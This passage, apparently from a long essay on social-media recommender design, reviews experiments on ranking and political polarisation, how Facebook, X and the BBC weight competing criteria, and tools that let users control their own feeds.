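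If the rankings did nothing and the ten main outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one passing a 5% test by chance would be about 40%. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the researchers had decided in advance to combine the five alternatives, and all five pointed towards less polarisation. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, but those who dropped out did not differ noticeably between the groups, so the dropout mainly makes the estimates less precise.

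Add News tests whether putting reputable news in people's feeds improves their beliefs. Its designers chose outlets that both NewsGuard and a similar service, Ad Fontes, rated as highly reliable. Before the software matched posts to each user's interests, a quarter came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the middle. For each of 50 posts from the user's recent feeds, the software found the five most similar news posts, then favoured those that came up most often. Added news made up at most 15% of a user's daily posts, and the software removed nothing to make room for it.

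This arm reduced polarisation as much as any other, but its users did no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The test used only five headlines per survey, so it could have missed what people learned about other stories. Still, a platform can't use this result as evidence that adding reputable news improves people's knowledge. The users also reported the worst experience. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's blog, suggests that news about the other side may be depressing. If so, some of the users who said they saw something "bad for the world" may have been reading accurate reports of bad events.

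### Hostile posts and extreme users

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X. They used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. The 1,256 participants used their normal feeds for three days in the summer of 2024. For the next seven days, the researchers moved hostile posts down some people's feeds, added more to others', and left the control groups' feeds unchanged.

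People who saw fewer hostile posts finished 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more finished 2.48 degrees cooler. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as estimated. During the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness out of 100, but the researchers found no difference in emotions afterwards. Time on the site, likes and reposts didn't change significantly. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

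Stray and colleagues treat their 1.5 degrees as similar to this result, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, so it partly reflects cooler feelings towards their own side. The comparable effect in the Challenge is therefore probably smaller than 1.5 degrees. It may be smaller than the effect Piccardi and colleagues found because the Challenge lasted longer, changed feeds more gently, or included people who saw little politics. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% politics.

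Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation when researchers switched people to a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources. One explanation is that these changes don't target hostility directly. A chronological feed, for example, removes some angry posts that the algorithm would have promoted but can add others from people who post all day. The same explanation fits the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, in which X's algorithm shifted some political opinions but, as Stray and colleagues note, not dislike of the other party.

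The Facebook results may also be flawed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* objects that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm during the study, after the 2020 election. These changes reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed, so the study compared the chronological feed with an unusually careful version of the algorithm. This is a strong objection to conclusions about misinformation, but it is less clear that the normal algorithm would have made people dislike the other party more.

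A study on Bluesky, a social network where outsiders can build feeds, tried reducing the influence of extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the researchers assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave lower positions to posts by people who post constantly. Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common afterwards. People with the engagement feed also believed their network was more hostile to the other party.

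The feed that limited extreme users showed less outrage and toxic content than the engagement feed, and its users judged more accurately what others considered acceptable to post. They also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement feed did. This is encouraging given the worse experiences in the Challenge, but the reported benefits don't include users disliking the other party less. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the study is weaker evidence about a network where both parties are well represented.

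According to the university's description, the feed in the study led by William Brady made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. That is a decision about content, although Brady said in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that the researchers made no such decision and only evened out users' influence. Even limiting people who post constantly requires a view about how much influence one person should have.

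If citizens need an accurate picture of how angry their neighbours are, a feed can also be too calm. One of the four studies in *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* used a simulated social network and found that engagement ranking led people to overestimate how often others posted moralising political content. A bridging algorithm reduced this content but led people to underestimate how common some of it was.

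### Whether effects this small matter

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) rejects the popular belief that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. Budak also helped design the Challenge, which is consistent with this view because a platform can have a reason to reduce a harm even if most of it comes from elsewhere. A small effect on each of a hundred million people may also matter more than a large effect on a few. Other ways of reducing polarisation, such as a single conversation or quiz, have an average effect of 5.4 degrees that tends to wear off, whereas a platform can keep a new ranking running for years.

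The Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, because it would then apply to phones, users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts, and creators would have a reason to change what they make. These effects are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. Creators might also learn to imitate whatever the ranking rewards, such as a compassionate tone, while misleading people just as much.

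Another difficulty is that these experiments measured the feelings of the people whose feeds changed, whereas an external effect happens to someone else. If Ben feels 1.5 degrees warmer towards Ana's party, Ana benefits only if he treats her differently, votes differently or is less willing to excuse violence. The Challenge found no change in support for violence, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether dislike of the other party weakens support for democracy. There is therefore better evidence that feeds can change political feelings than that these changes protect other people.

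### Warranted anger and useful conflict

One of the two successful rankings in the Challenge moved posts down for expressing moral outrage, which its designers defined as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the post author's ethical standards. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone has actually done wrong, so the ranking would also count against posts by parents who are justifiably furious that a council hid lead in a school's water supply.

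A better-designed ranking could treat anger at what someone did differently from contempt for a whole group. The method that Piccardi and colleagues used partly does this, because it moves an angry post down only if the post also expresses several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes. But one of the eight attitudes is opposition to bipartisanship, and refusing to compromise is sometimes right. A platform would have to check which posts its software flags, including how often it mistakes a justified accusation for an attack.

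In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) objects to reducing polarization as an aim. He argues that a platform that tries hard to lower a measure of division may come to treat dissent as a problem. Climate campaigners, for example, might have to soften alarming news to reach anyone. He also thinks societies sometimes need people with extreme views to make progress.

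American history supports him. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 57% of Americans said that sit-ins and other demonstrations would hurt Black people's chances of integration in the South. A ranking that required approval from both supporters and opponents of segregation would have hidden much of the civil rights movement. A ranking that penalized contempt instead might have hidden less of it, since Martin Luther King condemned segregation while appealing to values he shared with his opponents. The choice of bridging method therefore matters a great deal to people with an unpopular cause.

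In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report for the Belfer Center (2022), Ovadya accepts that heavy-handed bridging might stifle activism, and calls for research on how to distinguish constructive from destructive conflict. This answers Clyde only if researchers can reliably tell the two apart. A more cautious option is to leave dissenting posts where they are and add information. Tech Policy Press' *Can Social Media Bring Us Together?* describes a proposal to label posts with the communities that widely accept them or are divided over them. However, the proposal would also rank posts partly by what communities have in common.

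Reducing dislike can also be a mistake. If a party starts to excuse attacks on its opponents, people who feel colder towards it may be judging it correctly. A platform that measures success only by warmth would count their reaction as a failure. It would be better to also track support for violence and the accuracy of people's beliefs about the other side, as the Challenge did.

### Choosing a social goal

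Critics say that a company shouldn't decide how citizens feel about political parties. Ovadya replies that no ranking is neutral, so a company that ranks by engagement or recency also influences politics. This is true, but it doesn't make all goals equally acceptable. Ceasing to reward provocation is different from trying to make people like a party, even if both change how people feel.

Some goals are much less controversial than others. Nearly everyone, whatever their party, wants fewer threats against election workers. Warmth between parties is more contested, because some politicians win votes by telling supporters that the other side is dangerous, and some voters agree with them. Choosing which divide to bridge is also a political decision. American experiments use Democrats and Republicans, but a divide between landlords and tenants or between religious groups might matter more elsewhere.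 A small minority's views may also disappear if the ranking is based only on approval from the two largest groups.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects on Democrats and Republicans, which is some reassurance that their method doesn't favour one side. But a ranking can affect both parties' supporters equally while lowering many more posts from one party than the other. It can also worsen the experience of some users more than others. In the Challenge, reported experience declined by about 0.05 standard deviations for Democrats. For everyone else the decline was 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero. A platform should publish such differences so that people can object to them, though this doesn't settle who may set the goal.

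### What users might give up for a calmer feed

If effects on other people count, a worse experience for users doesn't by itself make a recommendation bad. Drivers pay for catalytic converters that mainly benefit the people who breathe their exhaust, and few people think the drivers' annoyance is a decisive objection. But regulators can show that the converters remove poisonous gases, whereas the benefit of a slightly warmer feeling towards the other party is uncertain. The Challenge's reduction in polarisation (0.027 standard deviations) is also about the same size as the decline in users' experience (0.038), so anyone who dismisses the decline as negligible can't consistently treat the reduction as important without explaining why polarisation matters more.

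A platform may not have to choose between its users' experience and the effects on other people. Adding news and ranking toxic posts lower reduced polarisation by almost the same amount, but only the added news clearly made users' experience worse. The differences between the rankings are uncertain, so this needs another test. If the result holds up, a platform could get the same benefit with less harm to users' experience by ranking toxic posts lower, provided that it can avoid demoting posts that express justified anger.

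Surveys about people's own feeds can't show what they would give up for a shared benefit. In the town where everyone watches angry clips, a resident asked about their own feed would keep the clips, but would vote to remove them from everyone's feed. A platform could ask its users both questions. Ben might refuse to swap the clip for a hobby video if he were the only one doing so, but agree if people on Ana's side gave up their angry clips too.

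## How competing criteria are combined in a working system

A platform might judge items by three criteria: whether users endorse them, how reliable their sources are, and how they affect other people. It still has to put one item first. Engineers can combine the criteria in a weighted sum, exclude items that fail a minimum standard and rank the rest, or rank items by one criterion and then adjust the order. These methods can put different items at the top of the same user's feed even when every prediction is correct.

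### Adding the criteria together

A weighted sum of criteria works like the engagement score. Suppose the platform gives endorsement a weight of s, between 0 and 1, and splits the rest equally between the source rating and the effect on others:

**score = s × endorsement + (1 − s)/2 × source rating + (1 − s)/2 × effect on others**

With the earlier figures, Ben's scores are 0.15 + 0.65s for the political clip, 0.75 − 0.45s for the news report and 0.5 + 0.1s for the hobby video.

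| Weight on endorsement (s) | Political clip | News report | Hobby video | First for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.345 | 0.615 | 0.530 | News report |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.550 | Hobby video |
| 0.7 | 0.605 | 0.435 | 0.570 | Political clip |

The report comes first when s is below 5/11 (about 0.45), the hobby video when s is between 5/11 and 7/11 (about 0.64), and the clip when s is above 7/11. Ana gets the report at every value of s because it beats the other two items on all three criteria. The platform needs to know s only when no item is best on every criterion.

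No data can determine s. We have assumed that the predictions are correct, so better predictions can't help anyone choose between 0.3 and 0.7. Research could show the effects of each choice, such as how many users would leave or how much hostility would spread, but someone would still have to decide how many lost users a given fall in hostility is worth. The equal split is also a choice. If s is 0.5 and the platform puts the other half entirely on the source rating, the report outscores the hobby video by 0.60 to 0.55.

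### Minimum standards and later adjustments

Suppose the platform instead requires a source rating of at least 0.4 and ranks the rest by endorsement. The clip drops out, so Ben gets the hobby video and Ana gets the report. Ben gets the same result with any minimum above 0.2 and up to 0.5. With a higher minimum, the hobby video drops out too, and he gets the report, which he probably wouldn't approve of seeing.

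A minimum standard suits requirements that popularity shouldn't outweigh, such as a ban on videos of child abuse. It works less well for qualities that come in degrees. With a cutoff of 0.4, a source rated 0.39 is excluded however much people value its work, while one rated 0.41 competes on equal terms with one rated 0.9.

Adjusting the order afterwards is gentler. The platform could rank Ben's items by endorsement and then halve the score of anything from a source rated below 0.4. The clip falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which puts it behind the hobby video but ahead of the report, so Ben can find it by scrolling. This method can also take account of the list as a whole, since five clips by one author may make a dull feed even if each deserves a high score.

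X uses all three methods. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August 2026 code first computes a weighted sum of predicted reactions. An author's first post then keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, with a minimum of 25% for later posts. Posts by accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their scores. Separate rules determine whether a post can appear at all, and they include 26 more checks for posts by accounts the user doesn't follow. Ben might therefore see a post by someone he follows that the same rules would hide from Ana, who doesn't follow that person.

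Combining criteria can produce results that nobody intended. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes internal Facebook documents about posts the company wanted fewer people to see. Facebook could halve such a post's score, which worked for typical posts because they scored only a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, which was enough to put a post at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

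### Whether the criteria share a scale

A weighted sum assumes that a given gain in source reliability is always worth the same amount of endorsement. In the example, endorsement is a probability, but the source rating and the effect on others have no natural units. If an engineer rescales each of those two columns so that the lowest item scores 0 and the highest scores 1, the order of the items and the relative gaps between them stay the same. But with s at 0.5, Ben now gets the report instead of the hobby video. So the meaning of "half the weight" depends on the chosen scales.

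Designers can deal with this by comparing whole feeds, deciding which they think is better, and working back to the weights that would produce it. A deeper worry is that there may be no correct rate of exchange. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other, and a third could be better than one of them but not the other. An editor might think that neither the clip nor the report is better for Ben. A slightly funnier clip would be better than the original, but the editor might still not think it better than the report. If the clip and the report had been exactly equal in value, the funnier clip would have been better than the report. A weighted sum can't represent the editor's view, because when s is 6/11 the clip and the report have equal scores, and the slightest improvement puts the clip ahead.

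A platform has to rank items, and if it does so consistently, its choices imply a rate of exchange between its criteria. That doesn't make the rate correct. A person can choose to become a musician instead of a lawyer, for example, without believing that music is worth a particular amount of law.

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues similarly say that no single definition of value fits all recommenders, partly because people disagree politically and partly because value depends on context. They add that people still share many values. Even without a common scale, a platform can reject items that are worse on every criterion, as the clip and the hobby video are for Ana, and set minimum standards on individual criteria. When these steps leave more than one item, as they can for Ben, the platform can explain its weights but can't prove them right.

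### Facebook's points

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would promote posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family. The announcement included no numbers.

Three years later, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported the numbers from internal documents. Facebook measured the change with a points system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Unlike X's weights, which multiply predicted probabilities, these points counted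 things people had done, so they directly set how many likes a comment was worth.

Facebook had two reasons to give comments a high value. Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others. But the documents also show that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. The value alone doesn't show which reason mattered more.

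The results were mixed by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. A political party in Poland told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from about half to 80%. This was the party's own estimate, and it had reason to blame Facebook for its tone, but Facebook heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

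Facebook then spent years revising the value of emoji reactions. The table, based on Merrill and Oremus's account, shows how much each counted compared with a like.

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Some staff wanted to give angry reactions less weight, but one pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The proposal depended on senior managers accepting "different values for different reaction types", and Facebook dropped it at the last minute. An employee later described this as the cautious choice. But giving every emotion the same weight is also a judgement about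 how much anger should count, and for three years it helped spread posts that made people angry.

When Facebook finally set the weight of the anger reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were just as active as before. This evidence was useful because it showed that the feared loss of activity did not happen. If activity had fallen by 5%, Facebook would still have had to decide how much misinformation to tolerate to avoid that loss.

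### The weights X has published

Outsiders learned Facebook's weights from leaked documents, but Twitter published its own in 2023. The formula first released gave a reply 54 times the weight of a like, based on figures in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The company soon revised the file, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. In the August 2026 code, a like still has a weight of 0.5 but a reply has only 5, so the ratio has fallen from 27 to 10. The prediction models also changed between these versions, so the ratios don't measure exactly how much less replies now affect the feed.

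X published its timeline code in January 2026 without the weights, so readers could tell that a block lowered a post's score and a reply raised it, but not by how much, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and objected that it only appeared auditable. X largely addressed the complaint about weights in its August release, which made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. An X executive told TechCrunch, in an interview quoted on Slashdot, that people could run parts of the ranking system themselves.

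Outsiders who know the weights can calculate which posts would rise or fall if X changed one. They can also separate the technical reasons for a weight from the other reasons. For example, a report (−234) has a much larger weight than a like (0.5) partly because reports are rare. X boosts friends' posts because it wants more conversation between friends. When two people follow each other, it raises the reply weight for their original posts from 5 to 20.

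### Letting tests decide

Technology companies often choose such numbers with A/B tests. They randomly assign users to the current version or a new one, then compare the groups on chosen metrics. This works well for measuring what a change does during the test. But if the new version raises comments by 2% and lowers satisfaction by 1%, the company still has to decide whether to launch it, which is the same problem as choosing s.

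Facebook faced such a decision in 2020. Its algorithm favoured posts that people were likely to pass along a chain of reshares, and early tests showed that weakening this preference on health and civic topics reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change that spring. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", that is, a significant loss of "meaningful social interactions".

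Zuckerberg was using the interactions metric as a minimum standard for the whole system. A change that reduced interactions too much would fail, however much misinformation it prevented. This rule makes decisions quick and predictable, but it gives the protected metric an advantage that a weighted sum wouldn't, because no improvement elsewhere can make up for too large a loss in it.

A test on a small share of users also misses any change in what publishers and parties post, so it couldn't have predicted what happened in Poland.

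### Naming, labelling and adjusting

Stray and colleagues examined how large companies had changed their recommenders and found a pattern with three phases. First, designers notice a problem and give it a name, such as "clickbait". People then label examples, and engineers train software on the labels to recognise new cases. Finally, engineers adjust the system to show less of the named thing, or more of it if it is good. Platforms rarely begin by listing all their values and choosing weights for them.

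A platform can adjust its recommendations for a new goal, such as reducing clickbait, at several points. During training, it can add the goal to those the model is already trained to meet. Before a launch, it can measure how common clickbait is under each version and prefer versions with less. When a user opens the app, the platform can remove or reorder individual items.

Most of the value judgements come before the adjustment. Spotify, for example, defined a playlist as fair if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. Software can check this easily, but a playlist could pass while leaving out nearly all female artists. If Spotify had chosen to address a different problem, the same engineers could have built a check for it just as well.

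Stray and colleagues' main criticism is that companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and that fixing one can cause another. For example, ranking by time spent may reduce clickbait but encourage addiction. They also point out that designers notice the problems that affect people like themselves. A team may never name a fault that harms speakers of a language none of its members know, so no one will label examples of it.

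### Editors at the BBC

The BBC begins with the purposes set out in its Royal Charter, which requires it to inform, educate and entertain, to help people understand the world, and to serve all the communities of the United Kingdom. Broadcasters were choosing what to recommend long before they had recommender systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes in *Inform Educate Entertain...and Recommend* (2022) that deciding what leads the evening news is an act of recommendation.

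*Recommenders with values*, an account by the BBC's team, says that no metric captures these purposes, so the team has no clearly defined function for its software to maximise and relies on editors' judgement instead. Editors collect material likely to cause trouble, such as political or distressing stories, and data scientists run it through a prototype. The editors score and comment on the results. The data scientists then adjust the algorithm and add "business rules", which block some items and raise or lower others. They repeat this until the scores reach a threshold. The recommender must then stay above a quality threshold for several weeks before the public sees it.

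At the BBC, editors decide whether a recommender as a whole meets a minimum standard. But once it is live, the team judges its success mainly by how often people click, a measure the team calls naive. Partnership on AI's *Beyond engagement* also found that engagement dominated recommendations at public-interest organisations, including the BBC.

Clicks are a safer guide at the BBC than on X because the BBC made or commissioned everything it recommends and editors have already checked it. The BBC's method would therefore be hard to copy on a platform where anyone can post. Another of the team's ideas, showing one row of items chosen for the individual and another chosen by editors, would transfer more easily. Ben could then see the clip at the top of one row and the report at the top of the other. The service wouldn't need to score them on one scale, but it would have to decide which row goes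 higher on the page.

Commercial newsrooms work in much the same way. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the LA Times and Der Spiegel. Twelve of the 15 said business rules were an important part of their systems, and editors at public and private organisations shaped recommendations in similar ways. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how such rules work than of how common they are.

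One interviewee's recommender had linked a story about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors thought the pairing might be inappropriate, and the interviewee agreed that not everything about Jewish people should lead to the Holocaust. A similarity measure wouldn't have caught this, because similarity was the reason the software paired the stories. Rules can also conflict. Another interviewee said that different teams in the same organisation had written different versions of a rule against recommending political programmes, and that neither was right or wrong. A viewer could then get political recommendations in one part of a service but not another, though nobody had decided that this should happen.

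Two of the nine organisations did not personalise news at all. One had tried personalisation for six months but removed it because it conflicted with the organisation's ethos and it preferred to treat every reader the same. A shared page avoids choosing a different item for Ana and Ben, but its editors have to weigh the two readers' tastes against each other.

### Setting a target for the mix

Editors may care less about any one article than about the overall balance. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, present a method called NAILS that moves recommendations towards a chosen mix of categories without retraining the model. It multiplies each article's predicted probability by a ratio:

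**adjusted probability ∝ original probability × (target share of category ÷ current share of category)**

The symbol ∝ means the system then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a site's model currently gives entertainment 80% of its recommendations and news 20%, and the editors want 60% and 40%. The system multiplies the probabilities of entertainment articles by 0.75 and those of news articles by 2. For a reader with a probability of 0.7 for an entertainment article and 0.3 for a news article, the adjusted probabilities are about 0.47 and 0.53, so the news article moves to first place. For a reader who starts at 0.9 and 0.1, they are about 0.77 and 0.23, so the entertainment article stays first. The multipliers are the same for everyone, but they change the order mainly for readers whose original probabilities were closer together.

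A setting called λ (lambda) mixes the old probabilities with the new ones, from no adjustment at 0 to the full adjustment at 1. At 0.5, the first reader's probabilities are about 0.58 for the entertainment article and 0.42 for the news article, which puts the entertainment article back in first place. For this reader, the news article leads only when λ is above about 0.86.

Kruse and colleagues tested the method on records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, using two targets. One matched the mix of categories in the editors' lists of articles available for recommendation, and the other gave every category an equal share. Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved the model's predictions of what readers would click, while moving towards equal shares generally made them worse. A newspaper may therefore be able to follow its editors' priorities without losing clicks. But the test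 used past behaviour, so it doesn't show how readers would respond to the new lists.

NAILS also moved individual readers' lists only slightly closer to the editors' mix. With the version that always picks the highest-scoring articles, the distance between each reader's top ten articles and that mix fell from 3.80 to 3.42, where 0 is a perfect match. CaliRec, an older method that builds each list to match the target, reached 0.50. An editor who wants every reader to get a balanced list would have reason to prefer CaliRec, while one who cares about balance across the whole readership might accept more variation between readers.

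People still have to supply the categories, the target and λ, and the target is especially hard to agree on. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and asked them to pick a diverse set of five items from fifteen. Even among these public-service organisations, ideas of diversity varied so much that the researchers thought a standard definition was unlikely. They also describe an old disagreement in media studies over whether coverage should reflect society in proportion or give all people and ideas equal attention. In a town where 5% of people speak Welsh, the first view could justify giving Welsh-language stories 5% of recommendations, and the second could justify 50%. NAILS could use either figure as its target.

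The choice of categories can matter more than the shares. If the categories are topics such as crime and sport, the method treats a careful crime report and a false one alike, so a newspaper could hit its target exactly while showing people less accurate news. The newspaper could use source ratings as the categories instead, but then it would have to decide what share of recommendations poorly rated sources should get.

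## Leaving the decision to each user

Someone has to choose the weights in a feed, and the person who would choose best may not have the right to choose, which is called legitimacy. Ana can refuse a neighbour's advice on what colour to paint her kitchen, even if the neighbour has better taste, because it is her kitchen. An elected mayor has the right to set the library's budget even if a retired librarian would set a better one.

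Evidence about how well users choose their feeds therefore doesn't show whether they have a right to choose or whether a company may choose for them. Skill still matters in extreme cases, since a drunk man loses the right to drive his own car until he is sober.

### The argument from autonomy

Autonomy means running one's own life by one's own judgement. The argument from autonomy to user control has four steps:

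1. People have a right to make decisions that mainly concern their own lives, even when someone else would decide better.
2. What a person reads and watches mainly concerns that person.
3. On a large platform, the ranking largely determines what a person reads and watches.
4. Therefore, each user has a right to decide how the platform ranks items for them.

Most people accept the first premise for adults. The second is true of a hobby video but not of one that leads viewers to threaten a teacher. The third is true of anyone who scrolls through a feed, but less true of someone who mostly searches.

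Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Ana has a right to choose what she reads, but that doesn't entitle her to rearrange a newspaper's front page. She can buy another newspaper, and a platform could likewise tell her to use another app. But changing newspapers is easy, while leaving a social network means leaving the friends and groups who stay on it. So her right supports a claim to a real alternative more clearly than a claim to any particular setting. A platform could provide that alternative by letting other people supply the ranking.

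In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) ask why companies should decide how people experience their apps, and argue that no algorithm is free of values. This doesn't show that the decision belongs to users, because editors or the public might also claim it.

People also defend user control because users know their own needs. For example, some want to avoid unreliable posts altogether, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so they can talk to them about it. This argument depends on users making good decisions, so evidence that they choose badly would weaken it, but would have little effect on the argument from autonomy.

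### What users can change

User control can mean three things. A user can adjust settings within a platform's own system. They can choose a ranking made by someone else, an arrangement often called middleware. Or they can take their profile, the record of their reactions, to another recommender.

The table shows the main tools available in late 2026.

| Tool | What users can change | What the provider keeps |
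|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook: Your Algorithm | Topics to see more or less of | What the ranking aims for, and its weights |
| Threads: Dear Algo and Your Algo | Temporary requests for more or less of a topic | The same |
| TikTok: Manage Topics | Sliders for broad topics, and keyword filters | The same |
| Bluesky: custom feeds | The whole ranking, by choosing a feed | The network, and the feeds people start with |
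| MySky, a feed on Bluesky | Sources, weights and limits on repetition | How it measures each quality, and the starting weights |

Instagram's Your Algorithm tool lets users edit a list of topics that Instagram first fills in from their activity. Instagram began testing it on short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026, as Hutchinson reported in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026). Facebook's version also accepts requests in users' own words and can show follow-up questions when someone marks a post as interesting or not, according to Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026).

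On Threads, people first had to post their requests publicly. Since June 2026, they have been able to make private requests that last one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026). When a request expires, a user who still wants less stressful news has to ask again.

These tools mostly let users change the topics in a feed, but not the goal used to rank it. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists some of the predictions Facebook uses to rank recommended posts, including how long a user will look at a post and whether they will like, share or screenshot it. Users can ask for more posts like one they have seen, which temporarily raises the scores of similar posts, but the page describes no way to make viewing time count for less.

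Suppose the news report, like the clip, is about politics. If Ana asks for less politics, she may lose the report as well as the clip. If she asks for more, a system that ranks by viewing may favor the clip, because she is twice as likely to watch it to the end (0.8 against 0.4). A typed request for calm political reporting could help, but the company would still decide how much weight to give her request relative to its prediction of what she will watch.

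MySky, built by Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta's project, lets users change the goal as well. They can set how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, familiar authors and topics, and popular posts. They can also set the weights on predicted engagement and "constructiveness", which are equal by default. A separate panel shows why each post appeared. According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, more than 60,000 people use the feed each day.

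If we treat the invented scores for effects on others as constructiveness scores, MySky's starting weights rank the hobby video first for Ben (0.50) and the clip and the report tied for second (0.40 each). He can put the clip first by giving engagement more than twice the weight of constructiveness.

A user who disagrees with the definition of "constructive" can't change it and can only give the whole score less weight. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that the score rises with qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and respect, and falls with scapegoating and moral outrage. It adds that anger can be constructive. However, a score that falls with moral outrage may still count against justified anger.

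Bluesky users can also choose among thousands of other feeds. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* advertises a service that lets people build feeds without writing code and earn money from sponsorships. Someone who leaves a platform's ranking may therefore end up with another that depends on advertising. Feeds can also disappear, and SkyyCast's *The Best Bluesky Custom Feeds Worth Following* (2026) warns that their creators sometimes abandon them. Running all of MySky's software independently costs thousands of dollars a month, so its makers advise most developers to use MySky's own service. Using that service makes new feeds easier to build, but many may then rely on the same predictions.

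### Ranking by chosen values

Users can't ask for kinder posts, or for fewer posts that celebrate wealth, by choosing from a list of topics. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues tested controls for such requests in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. Each value had a weight from −1 to 1, and the system ranked each post by the weighted sum of its scores.

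If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −1, a post that scores 5 for caring and 3 for wealth gets a total of 2. A post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for wealth gets 4 and ranks higher.

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X answered a questionnaire about their values. The researchers collected about 270 posts at a time from each person's For You feed and made two feeds of 20 posts each. One kept X's order and the other favoured a value that mattered to that person. Participants correctly identified which feed expressed the value more in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were right about 90% of the time when the value was "caring", but did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting other people).

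In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Some could change only one weight, while others could change up to five or all 19. Those who changed one recognised their own feed in 72.6% of trials, and those who changed more did so in 61.5%. These figures overstate how often people could tell the feeds apart, because those who can't will still guess correctly half the time. If everyone who couldn't tell was guessing, people actually recognised their feed in about 45% of trials after changing one weight and 23% after changing several.

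Recognition didn't clearly keep falling as people changed more sliders. The researchers had not planned the comparison between one slider and several, so another study should check it. The comparison still suggests a problem for designers, because more sliders let people describe what they want more precisely but may make it harder to see whether they are getting it. Some participants with a limit complained that they couldn't adjust everything they cared about, and some with all 19 sliders complained of too many options.

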